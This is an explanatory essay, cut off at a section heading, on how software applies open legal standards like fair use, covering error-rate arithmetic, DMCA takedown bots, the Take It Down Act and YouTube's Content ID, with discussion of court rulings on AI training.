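# What automated enforcement of open legal standards teaches about machine judgment of norms

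## Open standards and how a machine's errors in applying them are counted

Automated enforcement is the use of software to find conduct that breaks a law or a platform's policy, and often to act on it, such as by removing a video or redirecting its advertising income. It has operated at large scale since the 2000s, mostly on the internet, where people upload far more material than any staff could inspect. Software can easily apply some norms, such as a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, which a camera can compare with a car's speed. Other norms depend on context. A clip of a song may be lawful if the speaker is reviewing the song, and a slur may be within policy if the writer is quoting it to object. Copyright bots, upload filters and speech classifiers have made such decisions for years, and language models now make them too. Courts, scholars and platforms have counted many of the mistakes.

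Anyone who counts mistakes assumes that a right answer exists and that somebody knows it. That assumption is safe for a speed limit but less safe for fairness or reasonable care, because of how lawmakers write such norms.

### Rules and standards

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, use a spill on a grocery store's floor to explain the difference between a rule and an open standard. A legislature could order stores to clean up every spill within three minutes. That would be a rule, because lawmakers would fix its conditions in advance. American injury law instead requires the store to take reasonable care under the circumstances. This is an open standard, because someone has to judge what it requires in each case.

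Louis Kaplow, a lawyer and economist, described the difference as one of timing in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Lawmakers work out the content of a rule before anyone acts, while a judge or jury works out the content of a standard afterwards. The thinking may be equally hard either way, but a rule requires it only once. A sensible three-minute rule for cleaning up spills takes one study of floors, falls and staffing. Under a reasonable care standard, each court repeats some of that study for the spill before it, and in the meantime every store manager has to guess what is required. Kaplow concluded that rules work better where the same conduct recurs often, and standards where cases are rare or unlike one another. Online uploads don't fit neatly into either category, because there are billions of them and they are unlike one another.

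A rule that gives stores three minutes to clear a hazard from the floor is easy to apply but can give the wrong result. A store that puts out a warning cone at once but takes four minutes to finish mopping has broken the rule, while a clerk can watch a toddler walk towards broken glass for two and a half minutes without breaking it.

Rules also have unclear cases. H. L. A. Hart, the British legal philosopher, called this open texture in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Under his example of a ban on vehicles in a park, a car is plainly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether roller skates are. It is also unclear whether the time in the three-minute rule starts when the bottle breaks or when an employee sees it. Hart gave two reasons why better drafting cannot remove this uncertainty. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not yet decided what they want in the combinations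 they did not foresee. More data helps only with the first problem. A machine with a timestamp for every spill in the country could calculate how long stores usually take to clean one up, but, as Patel and colleagues point out, reasonable care is also a judgment about how long they should take.

### The four fair use factors, applied to one video

Fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted work, is a standard in this sense. Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors for courts to weigh, without specifying how much each counts: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, the amount copied in relation to the whole, and the effect on the work's market or value.

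A critic might post a ten-minute review of a new 200-second single, play 20 seconds of its chorus, and earn advertising money from the review.

The first fair use factor, the purpose of the use, favors a critic who stops a song's chorus in her video to explain why the harmony fails. The statute lists criticism as an example of a fair use purpose, and courts ask whether a use is transformative, meaning that it adds a new purpose or character instead of substituting for the original. Her use is transformative, though the advertising money she earns from the video counts somewhat against her. If she had only played the chorus under her opening credits, she would be using it as theme music, which producers normally pay for, and the factor would favor the songwriter.

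The nature of the work favors the songwriter because a song is a creative work, but courts seldom give this much weight. The amount used is a tenth of the song, but courts consider the importance of the part used as well as its length. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled against a magazine that had printed about 300 words of Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir, partly because those words were the heart of the book. A chorus may be the heart of a song, though a critic can hardly discuss it without playing it.

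The remaining factor is the clip's effect on the market for the song. Few people would play 20 seconds of interrupted chorus instead of the single. Sales lost because the review is harsh do not count, because the Supreme Court held in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994) that copyright does not protect a work from criticism that kills demand for it. A songwriter who licenses short clips has a better argument for market harm, but how far it extends is contested.

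Most copyright lawyers would probably call the review fair and be much more doubtful about the credits music, but both videos contain the same 20 seconds. A system such as YouTube's Content ID, which compares uploads with rightsholders' reference files, detects the matching soundtrack. The match is a proxy, a measurable feature that a system detects in place of the norm it is meant to apply. In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) object to a newer proxy on similar grounds. When researchers get a language model to reproduce its training text, they often treat the result as a sign of infringement. Haviv and colleagues argue that such memorization is neither sufficient nor necessary for infringement. A single similarity score cannot serve for both novels and factual news articles. Copyright can protect a novel even against a rewording that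 keeps its characters and plot, they note, but it protects a factual news article only against near-verbatim copying.

### Counting the errors

Suppose for now that someone has supplied the correct answer for every item. A false positive is a lawful or permitted item that the system treats as a violation, and a false negative is a real violation that it lets through. Write FP and FN for how many there are of each, TP for the violations the system catches, and TN for the lawful items it leaves alone. Then:

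- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of lawful items that the system flags.
- False negative rate = FN / (FN + TP), the share of violations that it misses.
- Share of flags that are wrong = FP / (FP + TP).

People often mix up the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong, and the two can be very far apart. What separates them is the base rate, the share of all items that are violations before the system looks at them. Here is a filter with a false positive rate of 2 percent and a false negative rate of 10 percent, working through a million uploads:

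| Base rate | Violations caught | Lawful items flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9,000 | 19,800 | 69% |
| 20% | 180,000 | 16,000 | 8% |

The software is identical in both rows. A vendor can truthfully say that the filter leaves 98 percent of lawful uploads alone even when two out of three flags are mistakes. Checking only the flagged items gives the last column but neither of the two rates, because both rates depend on items that the filter left alone.

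Most filters produce a score, and somebody picks the threshold above which the system acts. Decision theory has a simple rule for picking it. Let p be the probability that an item is a violation, C_FP the cost of acting on a lawful item and C_FN the cost of leaving a violation up, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Acting does harm only if the item is lawful, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving the item alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when

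(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN.

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), and dividing gives the rule:

act when p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If blocking a lawful review does $30 of harm and leaving an infringing video up does $10, a filter minimizes expected harm by blocking only videos with more than a 75 percent chance of infringing. A company that loses $1 when it annoys an uploader and risks $19 in legal exposure when it misses an infringement minimizes its own expected loss by blocking anything above 5 percent. A video with a 40 percent chance of infringing therefore stays up under the first set of costs and comes down under the second, even though the estimate is the same. Some of what looks like bad judgment in a filter is a choice about whose costs to count.

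The rule also needs the right p, the probability of a violation, which a matching system does not supply. Suppose the software is 99 percent sure that a video contains a certain song, and 60 percent of videos that contain the song infringe. The probability of a violation is then 0.99 × 0.6, or about 0.59, which is below the 0.75 threshold. An operator who uses 0.99 as p will block the video anyway.

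### Where the correct answer comes from

Every ratio above depends on a reference judgment, the decision that an evaluator takes as correct when counting errors. For speeding, a calibrated radar gun can supply it. For fair use, only a court can give an authoritative answer, and few disputes reach a ruling because a lawsuit costs more than most clips are worth and most parties who sue settle. The cases that do reach a ruling tend to be ones that either side could imagine winning, so close calls are overrepresented in published rulings. Evaluators instead use the judgments of law professors or paid annotators, or the outcomes of a platform's own appeals. Annotators may read the norm differently from a judge, and appeals cover only the uploaders who complained. Patel and colleagues asked people and chatbots for reasonable quantities of various things and compared the spread of answers rather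 than their correctness, because the questions have no uniquely correct answer.

An evaluator who checks a machine's answer against a court's ruling may still have to choose between courts that disagreed. In 1984 *Vanity Fair* licensed Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the musician Prince so that Andy Warhol could use it as a reference for one illustration. Warhol made that illustration and fifteen other works from the photograph. After Prince died in 2016, Warhol's foundation licensed one of the others, an orange portrait, for a magazine cover, and Goldsmith received nothing. A trial judge in New York ruled for the foundation in 2019, reasoning that Warhol had turned a vulnerable-looking young man into an icon. In 2021 three appeals judges found that all four fair use factors favored Goldsmith, and said that judges should not act as art critics. The Supreme Court considered only the purpose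 of the use, and in 2023 it agreed with the appeals judges by seven votes to two. It focused on the foundation's licensing of the portrait to a magazine, which was much like what Goldsmith did with her own photographs. The facts were hardly disputed, yet the thirteen federal judges who ruled on the purpose of the use split, with ten for Goldsmith and three, including the Chief Justice, for the foundation.

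Judges have disagreed even more in the lawsuits over AI training. In June 2025, two judges of the same federal district in California ruled, two days apart, on companies that had trained language models on books. Both found the training to be fair use, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, but for conflicting reasons. In *Bartz*, William Alsup compared the authors' fear of competing books to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. In *Kadrey*, Vince Chhabria rejected that comparison and thought that a flood of machine-written books could often make training unlawful, but Meta won because the authors had brought too little evidence of it. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, sums up *Kadrey* as holding that training is usually not fair use and that Meta won because of poor lawyering. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (Yamada, 2026) notes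 that the *Bartz* ruling excluded Anthropic's library of pirated copies and that the *Kadrey* ruling was limited to the record before the court. Neither fair use ruling has been appealed. Anthropic settled *Bartz* for $1.5 billion, a sum that Copyright Alliance's *AI Copyright Lawsuit Developments in 2025* connects to the company's exposure over pirated copies.

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* had the opposite outcome. Ross built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from judicial opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, each pairing a question with passages graded from great to irrelevant. Many of the questions came from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters's editors write for its Westlaw database. Determining how much Ross had copied was laborious but feasible. Ross's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes that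 the memo questions closely resembled, and Judge Stephanos Bibas compared the texts and concluded that no reasonable juror could deny the copying of 2,243 of them.

The judge considered twice whether the copying was fair. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* recounts that in 2023 he largely declined to decide the case without a trial because the parties disputed the facts. In February 2025 he reconsidered and ruled the use unfair as a matter of law. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia affirmed on September 29, 2026, in the first ruling by a US appeals court on fair use in AI training. Writing for the panel in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case" in which Ross had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and aspired to compete directly.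 Ross asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question," according to the petition quoted in Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. The court refused on December 2, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*, reports that Ross will petition the Supreme Court.

These results are weaker evidence of disagreement than the Warhol case, because the facts differ. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, lists the differences: Ross's system generated no text, the headnotes were not very creative, and the product competed with Westlaw more directly than a chatbot competes with a novel. A judge could accept all three outcomes without contradiction. The disagreement between Alsup and Chhabria over market harm is harder to attribute to different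 facts, and it continues in the litigation against OpenAI in New York. There Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, argues that training was highly transformative and harmed no licensing market, and that licensing content at internet scale is impossible. Copyright Alliance (2026) tells the same judge that training has no transformative purpose and that robust licensing markets already exist.

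### How predictable fair use is

Famous cases exaggerate the disorder in fair use rulings, and several scholars have tried to measure it on larger samples. David Nimmer read some sixty opinions for a 2003 article and thought that the results would have been much the same if Congress had enacted a dartboard instead of the four factors. Barton Beebe's *An Empirical Study of U.S. Copyright Fair Use Opinions* (2008) covered 306 opinions from 1978 to 2005 and found more order. The court's findings on market effect and on purpose each matched the overall result in more than four fifths of opinions, while its finding on the nature of the work was much less closely associated with the result. These associations come from written opinions, though, and a judge who has already decided who should win can write up the factors to fit.

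Matthew Sag, who wrote the OpenAI brief, tried to avoid that problem in *Predicting Fair Use* (2012). He analyzed more than 280 cases using only features that the parties could have known before trial. A fair use finding was more likely when the defendant had copied only part of the work, or had moved it from a creative setting to an informational one or the reverse. Commercial use, which judges discuss at length, made little difference. Sag concluded that the doctrine is much more predictable than its critics say.

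His result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to train a machine on fair use, but it covers only disputes that reached a judge, and no one knows how well it applies to the many uploads that never will. Many of those are probably easier to decide. Practically any judge would rule against an uploaded copy of an entire film with nothing added, so a filter that lets it through has clearly made an error. But a filter that blocked Warhol's portrait in 2020 would have contradicted the only ruling then in force and agreed with the Supreme Court's later one, so counting the block as an error or a success would be a poor measure of the filter.

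A table of results doesn't distinguish a machine's mistakes from disagreement among judges. Suppose that ten judges would split seven to three on a type of video, and that the evaluator picks one of them at random to give the reference judgment. A machine that always gives the majority's answer will be scored wrong 30 percent of the time on average, and no machine can expect to do better. If such videos make up a fifth of the test set and everyone agrees about the rest, the lowest expected error rate is 6 percent. A reported 6 percent might then consist entirely of disagreement among judges, or a good part of it might be whole films that the machine failed to catch while its answers on the disputed videos happened to match the reference judgments. Asking several judges about each item would show which, at several times the cost, but the platform would still have to leave each disputed video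 up or take it down.

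## Automated copyright takedown notices

US copyright law gives websites a strong reason to take down disputed material without working out who is right. Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998, protects hosts and search engines from paying damages for their users' infringements. In exchange, they have to remove material promptly when a copyright owner complains about it. Large owners now use software to send these complaints, and the largest recipients use software to process them, often without anyone on either side looking at the material.

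### From notice to restoration

Suppose the owner of the song in the earlier example wants the critic's review off a video site. Under the procedure in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, the owner sends the site a notice identifying the song and the video, and states a good faith belief that neither the owner nor the law authorizes the use. The site must remove the video "expeditiously," which the statute does not define in hours or days, and then tell the critic. If she thinks the removal was a mistake, she can send a counter-notice. The site must then put the video back 10 to 14 business days later, unless the owner reports having sued her. So even if she replies within the hour and the owner never answers, her review of a new single stays offline for at least two weeks.

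The critic takes a greater legal risk than the owner. The owner swears under penalty of perjury only to having authority to act for the copyright holder, while the critic must swear under the same penalty that she believes the removal was a mistake, give her name, address and telephone number, and agree that a federal court may hear a case against her. Search engines don't have to offer a counter-notice process at all, because the counter-notice provisions cover a host's subscribers, and a site that appears in search results is not a subscriber of the search engine.

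### What *Lenz* asks of a sender

Fair use enters the procedure through the sender's statement that the law does not authorize the use, as the Ninth Circuit held in *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2016). The case arose from a 29-second video that Stephanie Lenz posted in February 2007 of her children dancing in the kitchen to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy." Universal Music, which enforced Prince's copyrights, had a legal assistant search YouTube for Prince's songs every day. According to the opinion, the assistant asked whether the song was recognizable and whether it was the focus of the video. His guidelines did not mention fair use. Although a person reviewed the videos, he applied a proxy for the legal standard. Universal included Lenz's video in a notice that listed more than 200 others, and YouTube restored it only after she found a lawyer and sent a second counter-notice.

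Lenz sued under section 512(f), which makes a sender liable for knowingly misrepresenting that material infringes. The court held that the law authorizes fair use, so a copyright holder must consider it before sending a notice and may be liable for failing to do so. But because the test of good faith is subjective, a sender who considers fair use and reaches an unreasonable conclusion is not liable.

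It is hard to say what considering fair use would mean for a program that matches song titles to file names. In its first opinion, in 2015, the court wrote that algorithms seemed an acceptable middle ground, for instance if they picked out uploads whose video and audio both matched the same work and that contained almost nothing else. Such a filter would catch whole films but would not have flagged Lenz's video, because she had filmed it herself. In March 2016 the court deleted the passage on algorithms, along with a statement that the sender's consideration "need not be searching or intensive," as Internet and Technology Law's *The Dancing Baby Returns* reports. The court did not replace them with another test. Davis Wright Tremaine's *9th Circuit Retcons Its Dancing Baby Fair Use Decision* (2016) points out that the subjective standard survived and that the court did not define how careful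 a review must be.

A sender can therefore still argue that it thought about fair use and decided that it probably didn't apply. *9th Circuit Sides With Fair Use in Dancing Baby Takedown Case*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog about the 2015 version of the opinion, describes this hypothetical defense. Judge Milan Smith, who dissented in part, argued that senders who know that they don't know whether their claim is true are knowingly misrepresenting it. That reading would have constrained bots much more, since a company that runs one usually knows that nobody has watched the video. The parties settled in 2018, so no jury ever decided whether Universal had acted in good faith.

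### What the bots sent

The best count of what automated senders produce is now dated. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, a study from Berkeley and Columbia, used Lumen, a public archive to which Google and a few other companies send the notices they receive. Between May and October 2013, the archive received about 108 million removal requests, 99.8 percent of them for Google's web search. The researchers drew a random sample of 1,826 requests, all apparently automated. They and a team of trained law students compared the work claimed in each request with whatever the link led to.

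They found that 28.4 percent of the requests raised clear questions about their validity. In 4.2 percent, the target plainly did not match the claimed work. For example, a British music trade body claiming works by the singer Usher asked Google to remove a link to the film *The House of Usher*, and an agent for HBO claiming the series *Girls* targeted an episode of *New Girl*. Another 7.3 percent had features that favor fair use, and most of these targeted remixes, mashups and cover versions. In 15.4 percent, the notice did not properly identify the work or the target, often because the link led to a page of search results.

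These categories are not equally good evidence of error. The mismatches are clear errors. A notice that links to a page of search results is defective, but the page may well contain pirated films. The researchers looked for features that favored fair use and did not attempt a full analysis. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection*, a hostile and detailed critique, objects that a cover version requires a license and that a remix is an adaptation, which the copyright owner controls. The first point is sound for ordinary covers. The second does not rule out fair use, because a parody of a song is also an adaptation, and the Supreme Court accepted in *Campbell* that a parody could be fair. So the 7.3 percent is the share of requests that someone should have reviewed, and the share that a court would have called fair is unknown.

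The count also leaves out some errors, because in about a quarter of cases the target had disappeared by the time the coders looked, and they gave the sender the benefit of the doubt.

These figures are all shares of flagged items, so they don't measure the false positive rate or the amount of piracy missed. They also depend heavily on which sites the senders targeted. More than two thirds of the requests concerned torrent sites and file search engines, where the base rate of infringement is very high, so even crude title matching will usually flag something infringing. If the same software searched music blogs, a larger share of its flags would be wrong. Some senders didn't check whether their targets still existed. For example, the enforcement company MarkMonitor sent more than 57,000 requests about file-sharing sites that had closed in 2012.

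### Human senders did worse

Automation is not the only cause of these problems, because people who write their own notices also send questionable ones. The same researchers coded 1,732 requests to Google Image Search, where individuals and small businesses mostly wrote their own notices, and found 70.2 percent questionable. One woman in Sweden had sent more than half of the sample, mainly to remove forum posts she considered defamatory, and none of her requests was a proper copyright complaint. Without her requests, the figure was 36.8 percent, still higher than for automated notices.

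| Problem | Automated requests, nearly all to web search | Image Search requests, without the Swedish sender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any question about validity | 28.4% | 36.8% |
| Work or target poorly identified | 15.4% | 2.9% |
| Possible fair use | 7.3% | 11.6% |
| Complaint not about copyright | 2.3% | 15.1% |

The bots and the people made different kinds of mistakes. People nearly always knew which picture they meant, but many misunderstood what copyright is for. A French theme park wanted an image removed because it no longer fitted the park's branding, and other senders objected to photographs of themselves that someone else had taken. The bots' notices seldom concerned anything except copyright, since companies had built the bots to enforce it, but the notices often identified the wrong item or no definite item.

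Older evidence also counts against blaming the software. In a 2006 study, Urban and Laura Quilter examined 876 notices from 2002 to 2005, when people wrote and sent most of them one at a time. They found serious questions about the copyright claim in 31 percent. Google later introduced web forms that reject notices without contact details. In a 2021 review of takedown research, Erickson and Kretschmer think accuracy has improved since then. The 2013 sample supports them on formalities such as signatures, but Urban and colleagues found that its notices had more problems than the earlier ones in identifying the work and the target.

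These figures don't show that a person would do worse than a bot at the same job. The image requests came from amateurs and mostly concerned social media, blogs and news sites, where lawful uses are common, while the bots worked for professionals pursuing pirates. A fair test would have people and bots judge the same pages, which neither sample does. Automation did increase the number of questionable requests. On the sample's figures, there were about 23,000 among the image requests in six months and about 30 million in the full set.

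### The objection that the sample was mostly Google's

The Nova Southeastern University critique criticizes journalists for reporting the 28 percent as a fact about all takedown notices, when nearly all of the sample had gone to Google, which had also helped pay for the study. The researchers had also warned about Google's dominance. Google's search engine is unusual in its size, its bulk submission tools and its program for trusted senders, who made more than 95 percent of the requests. The sample also lacked YouTube notices, which Google does not give the archive. Urban and colleagues also surveyed and interviewed hosts and copyright owners, and found that most of the hosts still received few notices and had staff read them, so the 28 percent should not be applied to a small photo-sharing site.

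The objection limits how far the result generalizes but does little to undermine it as a result about Google Search. According to the researchers, Google's gift gave it no say in the methods or findings. The gaps in the archive probably made senders look better than they were, because Google withheld some of the notices it had rejected. The critique also cites Google's own report for 2011, which showed it acting on 97 percent of requests, to question the finding that 28 percent were questionable. But Google's compliance rate is a poor reference for judging whether requests were valid, because Google had little reason to refuse them.

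### Five billion requests

The volume of requests has since grown far beyond that in the 2013 sample. In 2025 Google Search processed more than five billion removal requests, about 14 million a day, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. One company, Link-Busters, sent 3.2 billion of them, largely for book publishers. Google removed about 54 percent of the reported links and took no action on roughly 3 percent. A further 8 percent were repeats of earlier requests.

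The remaining 35 percent, more than 1.7 billion links, pointed to pages that were not in Google's index. Google blacklists these addresses to keep them out of later results. Some are new mirrors of pirate sites, and TorrentFreak reports that takedown bots may predict an address before Google has crawled it. In such a case, neither the bot nor Google's program has compared any content with a copyrighted work. The web address alone is probably a good proxy for infringement on Anna's Archive, a search engine for pirated books whose domains were the three most frequent targets, but it is useless for telling a review from a copy.

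There is no good reason to expect the old mismatch rate of 4.2 percent to have held, so multiplying it by five billion to get 210 million wrong targets a year would be unreliable. Link-Busters has a good record because it targets only a small set of pirate sites. Other senders still report Wikipedia entries, newspaper articles, dictionaries and government pages. Google usually catches these mistakes when the site is well known, so the ones it misses probably affect little-known sites.

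### Why hosts remove too much and users rarely object

A host risks far more money by leaving up an infringing video than by removing a lawful one. Courts can award up to $150,000 for each infringed work, while an uploader whose lawful video is removed can rarely recover anything from the host. Suppose a wrongful removal costs the host $1 in goodwill, and leaving an infringing video up carries a 1 percent chance of a $150,000 award, or $1,500 on average. By the threshold rule from the previous section, the host minimizes its own expected loss by removing anything with more than a 1 in 1,501 chance of infringing. A host with a careful review board told Urban and colleagues that it was "betting the company" whenever it rejected a notice.

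Hosts have behaved accordingly in field tests. In 2004 the Dutch researcher Sjoera Nas posted an 1871 text by Multatuli, one of the best-known Dutch authors, with a note saying it was in the public domain. She then complained to ten internet providers in the name of an invented rightsholder, and seven took the text down.

A counter-notice could correct such mistakes, but hardly anyone sends one. Only one of the companies that Urban and her colleagues questioned reported receiving more than a handful a year. Creators call the process scary and confusing, and most were unsure what fair use covers, according to *Fiesler and Zacher (2021)*, Copyright Evidence's summary of research on their experience. Twitter accounts also posted 3.2 percent fewer tweets after a takedown request, according to research cited by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015), though the researchers had not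 yet examined what kind of speech was lost.

A low number of counter-notices could also mean that most removals are correct, or that infringers find it easier to upload the file again. These explanations are hard to tell apart outside a laboratory, because nobody knows for each item whether it infringes. Fiala and Husovec (2022), in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, built a game in which the experimenters knew the right answer for each item. They paired up 148 students at Tilburg University. One player in each pair, standing in for a host, had 15 seconds to decide whether there was a path through a maze. Half the mazes had a path and represented infringing material, and the rest represented lawful material. The other player, standing in for the uploader, had 30 seconds to study the same maze. The instructions did not mention copyright.

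Both players began each round with 10 tokens. Each item the host wrongly kept raised the host's chance of losing everything earned in a set of five rounds by 10 percentage points, an expected loss of about 5 tokens. A removal cost the uploader 4 tokens and the host nothing. The uploader could pay 2 tokens to object, but the objection had only a 25 percent chance of getting through. If it did, the host lost 1 token unless it accepted the objection.

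With these numbers, over-removal is the sensible choice. A host who knows nothing about a maze expects to lose about 2.5 tokens by keeping the item and at most 0.25 by removing it. An uploader who objects pays 2 tokens for at most a one in four chance of getting 4 back.

The students playing hosts became less accurate as they learned that the game did not reward accuracy. They were wrong 28 percent of the time in the first 15 rounds and 42 percent of the time in the last 15. Nearly three quarters of the errors in those last rounds were wrongful removals, and hosts removed more than half of the items that should have stayed up. Uploaders objected to 20 percent of removals at first and to 12 percent later, and only one host changed a decision in the last 15 rounds.

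About half of the students played the later rounds with an outside body that could overrule the host. An uploader whose objection had failed could pay 5 tokens to appeal. If the appeal succeeded, the uploader received 8 tokens in compensation and recovered the original loss of 4, at the host's expense. In these rounds, uploaders objected to 44 percent of removals, and 75 percent of cases ended correctly, compared with 58 percent without the outside body. Hosts earned less and uploaders earned more, but their combined earnings did not change significantly.

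Most of that gain came from the appeals themselves, and Fiala and Husovec had programmed the outside body never to make a mistake, whereas a real one would sometimes be wrong. The hosts' first decisions were significantly more accurate only on the easy mazes, where 74 percent were right, against 61 percent without the threat of appeal. On the difficult mazes, accuracy stayed at about 55 percent. Better incentives can make a host look harder, but that may not be enough in a close fair use dispute. The European Union's Digital Services Act now provides for outside bodies to hear such disputes, although their decisions do not bind the platforms.

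### The Take It Down Act

Congress used the notice-and-removal model again in the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The act covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including realistic AI fakes. Since May 19, 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the duty, and a violation can cost a platform more than $50,000.

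Software is well suited to finding the identical copies, because it only has to compare files. Judging the original request is harder, because a picture doesn't show whether the person consented. A platform with two days to decide will mostly have to rely on the request itself. A valid request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a statement of good faith belief that the person shown did not consent. The requester does not swear to this under penalty of perjury. The act has no counterpart to section 512(f) for false requests and no counter-notice, and it does not require the platform to tell the uploader. It protects a platform from liability for removing an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful.

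A low threshold for removal is easier to justify here than in copyright. An image that stays online for a few days can do its victim lasting harm, while most people whose lawful picture is removed lose much less, so even someone who weighed the harm to everyone would accept more wrongful removals. The lack of any correction afterwards is harder to defend. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against such images and supported making their publication a crime, warned before the act passed that people would misuse the removal process.

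No public count of wrongful removals under the act appears to exist yet. The act does not require platforms to report how many requests they receive, refuse or later reverse. Researchers could not easily repeat the Berkeley and Columbia method either, because an open archive of these requests would lead readers to any images still online.

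## YouTube's Content ID

Most copyright enforcement on YouTube bypasses the notice procedure in section 512. In 2025, YouTube's matching system, Content ID, accounted for 99.48 percent of copyright actions on the site, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Most of these actions leave the video online and send its advertising income to whoever claims the music or pictures in it. The figures YouTube has published since 2021 suggest that the system is almost always right, but researchers who uploaded their own test videos found it wrong nearly half the time. Both sets of figures may be accurate, because they measure different things.

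### From reference file to claim

A rightsholder with access to Content ID gives YouTube a reference file, such as the recording of a song. Software reduces the file to a fingerprint, a compact summary of how the recording sounds or, for a film, how it looks. The fingerprint has to stay nearly the same when someone compresses the song, turns it down or talks over it. The software then looks for stretches of users' videos that match a reference file, and when it finds one, it places a claim on the video. YouTube reports that software made 99.63 percent of claims this way in the second half of 2023 and that rightsholders made the rest by hand.

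Content ID's matching can miss copies when people try to evade it by shifting the pitch of a song, mirroring the picture, changing its colors or putting a frame around it. It can also miss very short excerpts. If YouTube accepted looser matches, it would catch more of these copies but would also claim more videos that only resemble the reference file.

The rightsholder chooses in advance what happens to a claimed video. The main options are to block it, take its advertising income (which YouTube calls monetizing), or only track how many people watch it. *The Mistake So Bad, That Even YouTube Says Its Copyright Bot*, from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that has long criticized Content ID, explains that the software applies this choice as soon as it finds a match, so nobody at a record label has to look at the video.

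Suppose the critic from the earlier example posts her ten-minute review, which includes 20 seconds of the chorus, and the song's label has chosen to monetize. The software matches the chorus, and the advertising income goes to the label. The same thing would happen if she played those 20 seconds under her opening credits and never mentioned the song. If the label had chosen to block, both videos would be offline. The outcome depends on the matching soundtrack and the label's setting, not on what she says about the song. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) notes that content recognition algorithms in general can label material as unauthorized without any information about whether the use is legal. EFF goes further and argues that YouTube has in effect replaced fair use with its own rules, which are especially hard on anyone who uses music.

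Some of those rules have no counterpart in copyright law. Since October 2024, YouTube has classed new vertical videos of one to three minutes as Shorts. YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims* states that an active claim blocks any such video, whatever option the rightsholder chose. If the critic made her review a two-minute vertical video, a match that would otherwise only have redirected her income would block the review.

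### Dispute, appeal and removal

The critic can dispute the claim, but her dispute goes to the label. The label has 30 days to release or reinstate the claim, which expires if the label does nothing. If the label reinstates it, she can appeal, and the label then has seven days to release the claim or file a formal removal request. A removal request can take her video down and put a copyright strike on her channel, and three strikes can end the channel. She can answer the removal with a counter-notice, as she could after any other takedown. Uploaders facing a block can skip the dispute and appeal directly.

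YouTube does not rule on fair use at any of these steps. It says that it cannot know who owns a work or whether an uploader has a license, and that claimants and uploaders are usually best placed to settle this themselves. It does check that a counter-notice is complete and gives a clear reason. Its example of a bad reason is that the uploader gave credit to the copyright owner. In the second half of 2023, YouTube forwarded only about 21 percent of the counter-notices it received to the claimants.

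The duty to consider fair use that the Ninth Circuit recognized in *Lenz* applies to formal notices. EFF points out that the early steps of Content ID are not meant to invoke the DMCA, so the statute's weak deterrents against false claims do not apply to them. Of the 1,016,137,305 claims YouTube counted in the second half of 2023, 13,486, or about one in 75,000, led to a formal removal request after a failed appeal. The total number that led to formal requests was somewhat higher, because rightsholders can also file them at other stages. Still, in almost every case the label takes the income of the critic, or someone like her, without any legal duty to consider what she used the song for.

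### What YouTube's figures count

YouTube processed 2,502,941,368 Content ID claims in 2025, 14 percent more than the year before. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.513 percent, and won 67.42 percent of those disputes. The share of all claims that uploaders overturned is the product of the two:

0.00513 × 0.6742 ≈ 0.0035.

That is about 0.35 percent, or one claim in 290. The share was similar in the second half of 2023, when uploaders won 2,775,188 disputes and 97,175 appeals, together 0.28 percent of the claims.

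YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* (2021) counts a dispute as won by the uploader when the claimant releases the claim or lets the 30 days to respond run out. A label might let the time run out because it agrees that the claim was wrong, or because the video earns too little to make reading the dispute worthwhile. A lost dispute means only that the claimant stood by its own claim. Of the uploaders who lost a dispute in the second half of 2023, 94 percent did not appeal. Uploaders who appealed, whether after losing a dispute or without filing one, won 54 percent of the time. In 2025, uploaders who appealed won 75 percent of the time.

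The reference judgment in these statistics is therefore the claimant's own second decision or its failure to respond, and rarely a court ruling. In 2025, 10,698 claims reached the point where the rightsholder had to sue or give up, and fewer than 1 percent of those led to a lawsuit. That means at most about a hundred of the year's 2.5 billion claims could get a court ruling by that route.

The overturned share also leaves out some errors that YouTube itself corrects. A YouTube team looks for suspect reference files and asks the rightsholder to trim or withdraw them. If the rightsholder does not respond, YouTube removes the file and releases every claim based on it. Uploaders never need to dispute claims released this way.

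### An audit with videos of known status

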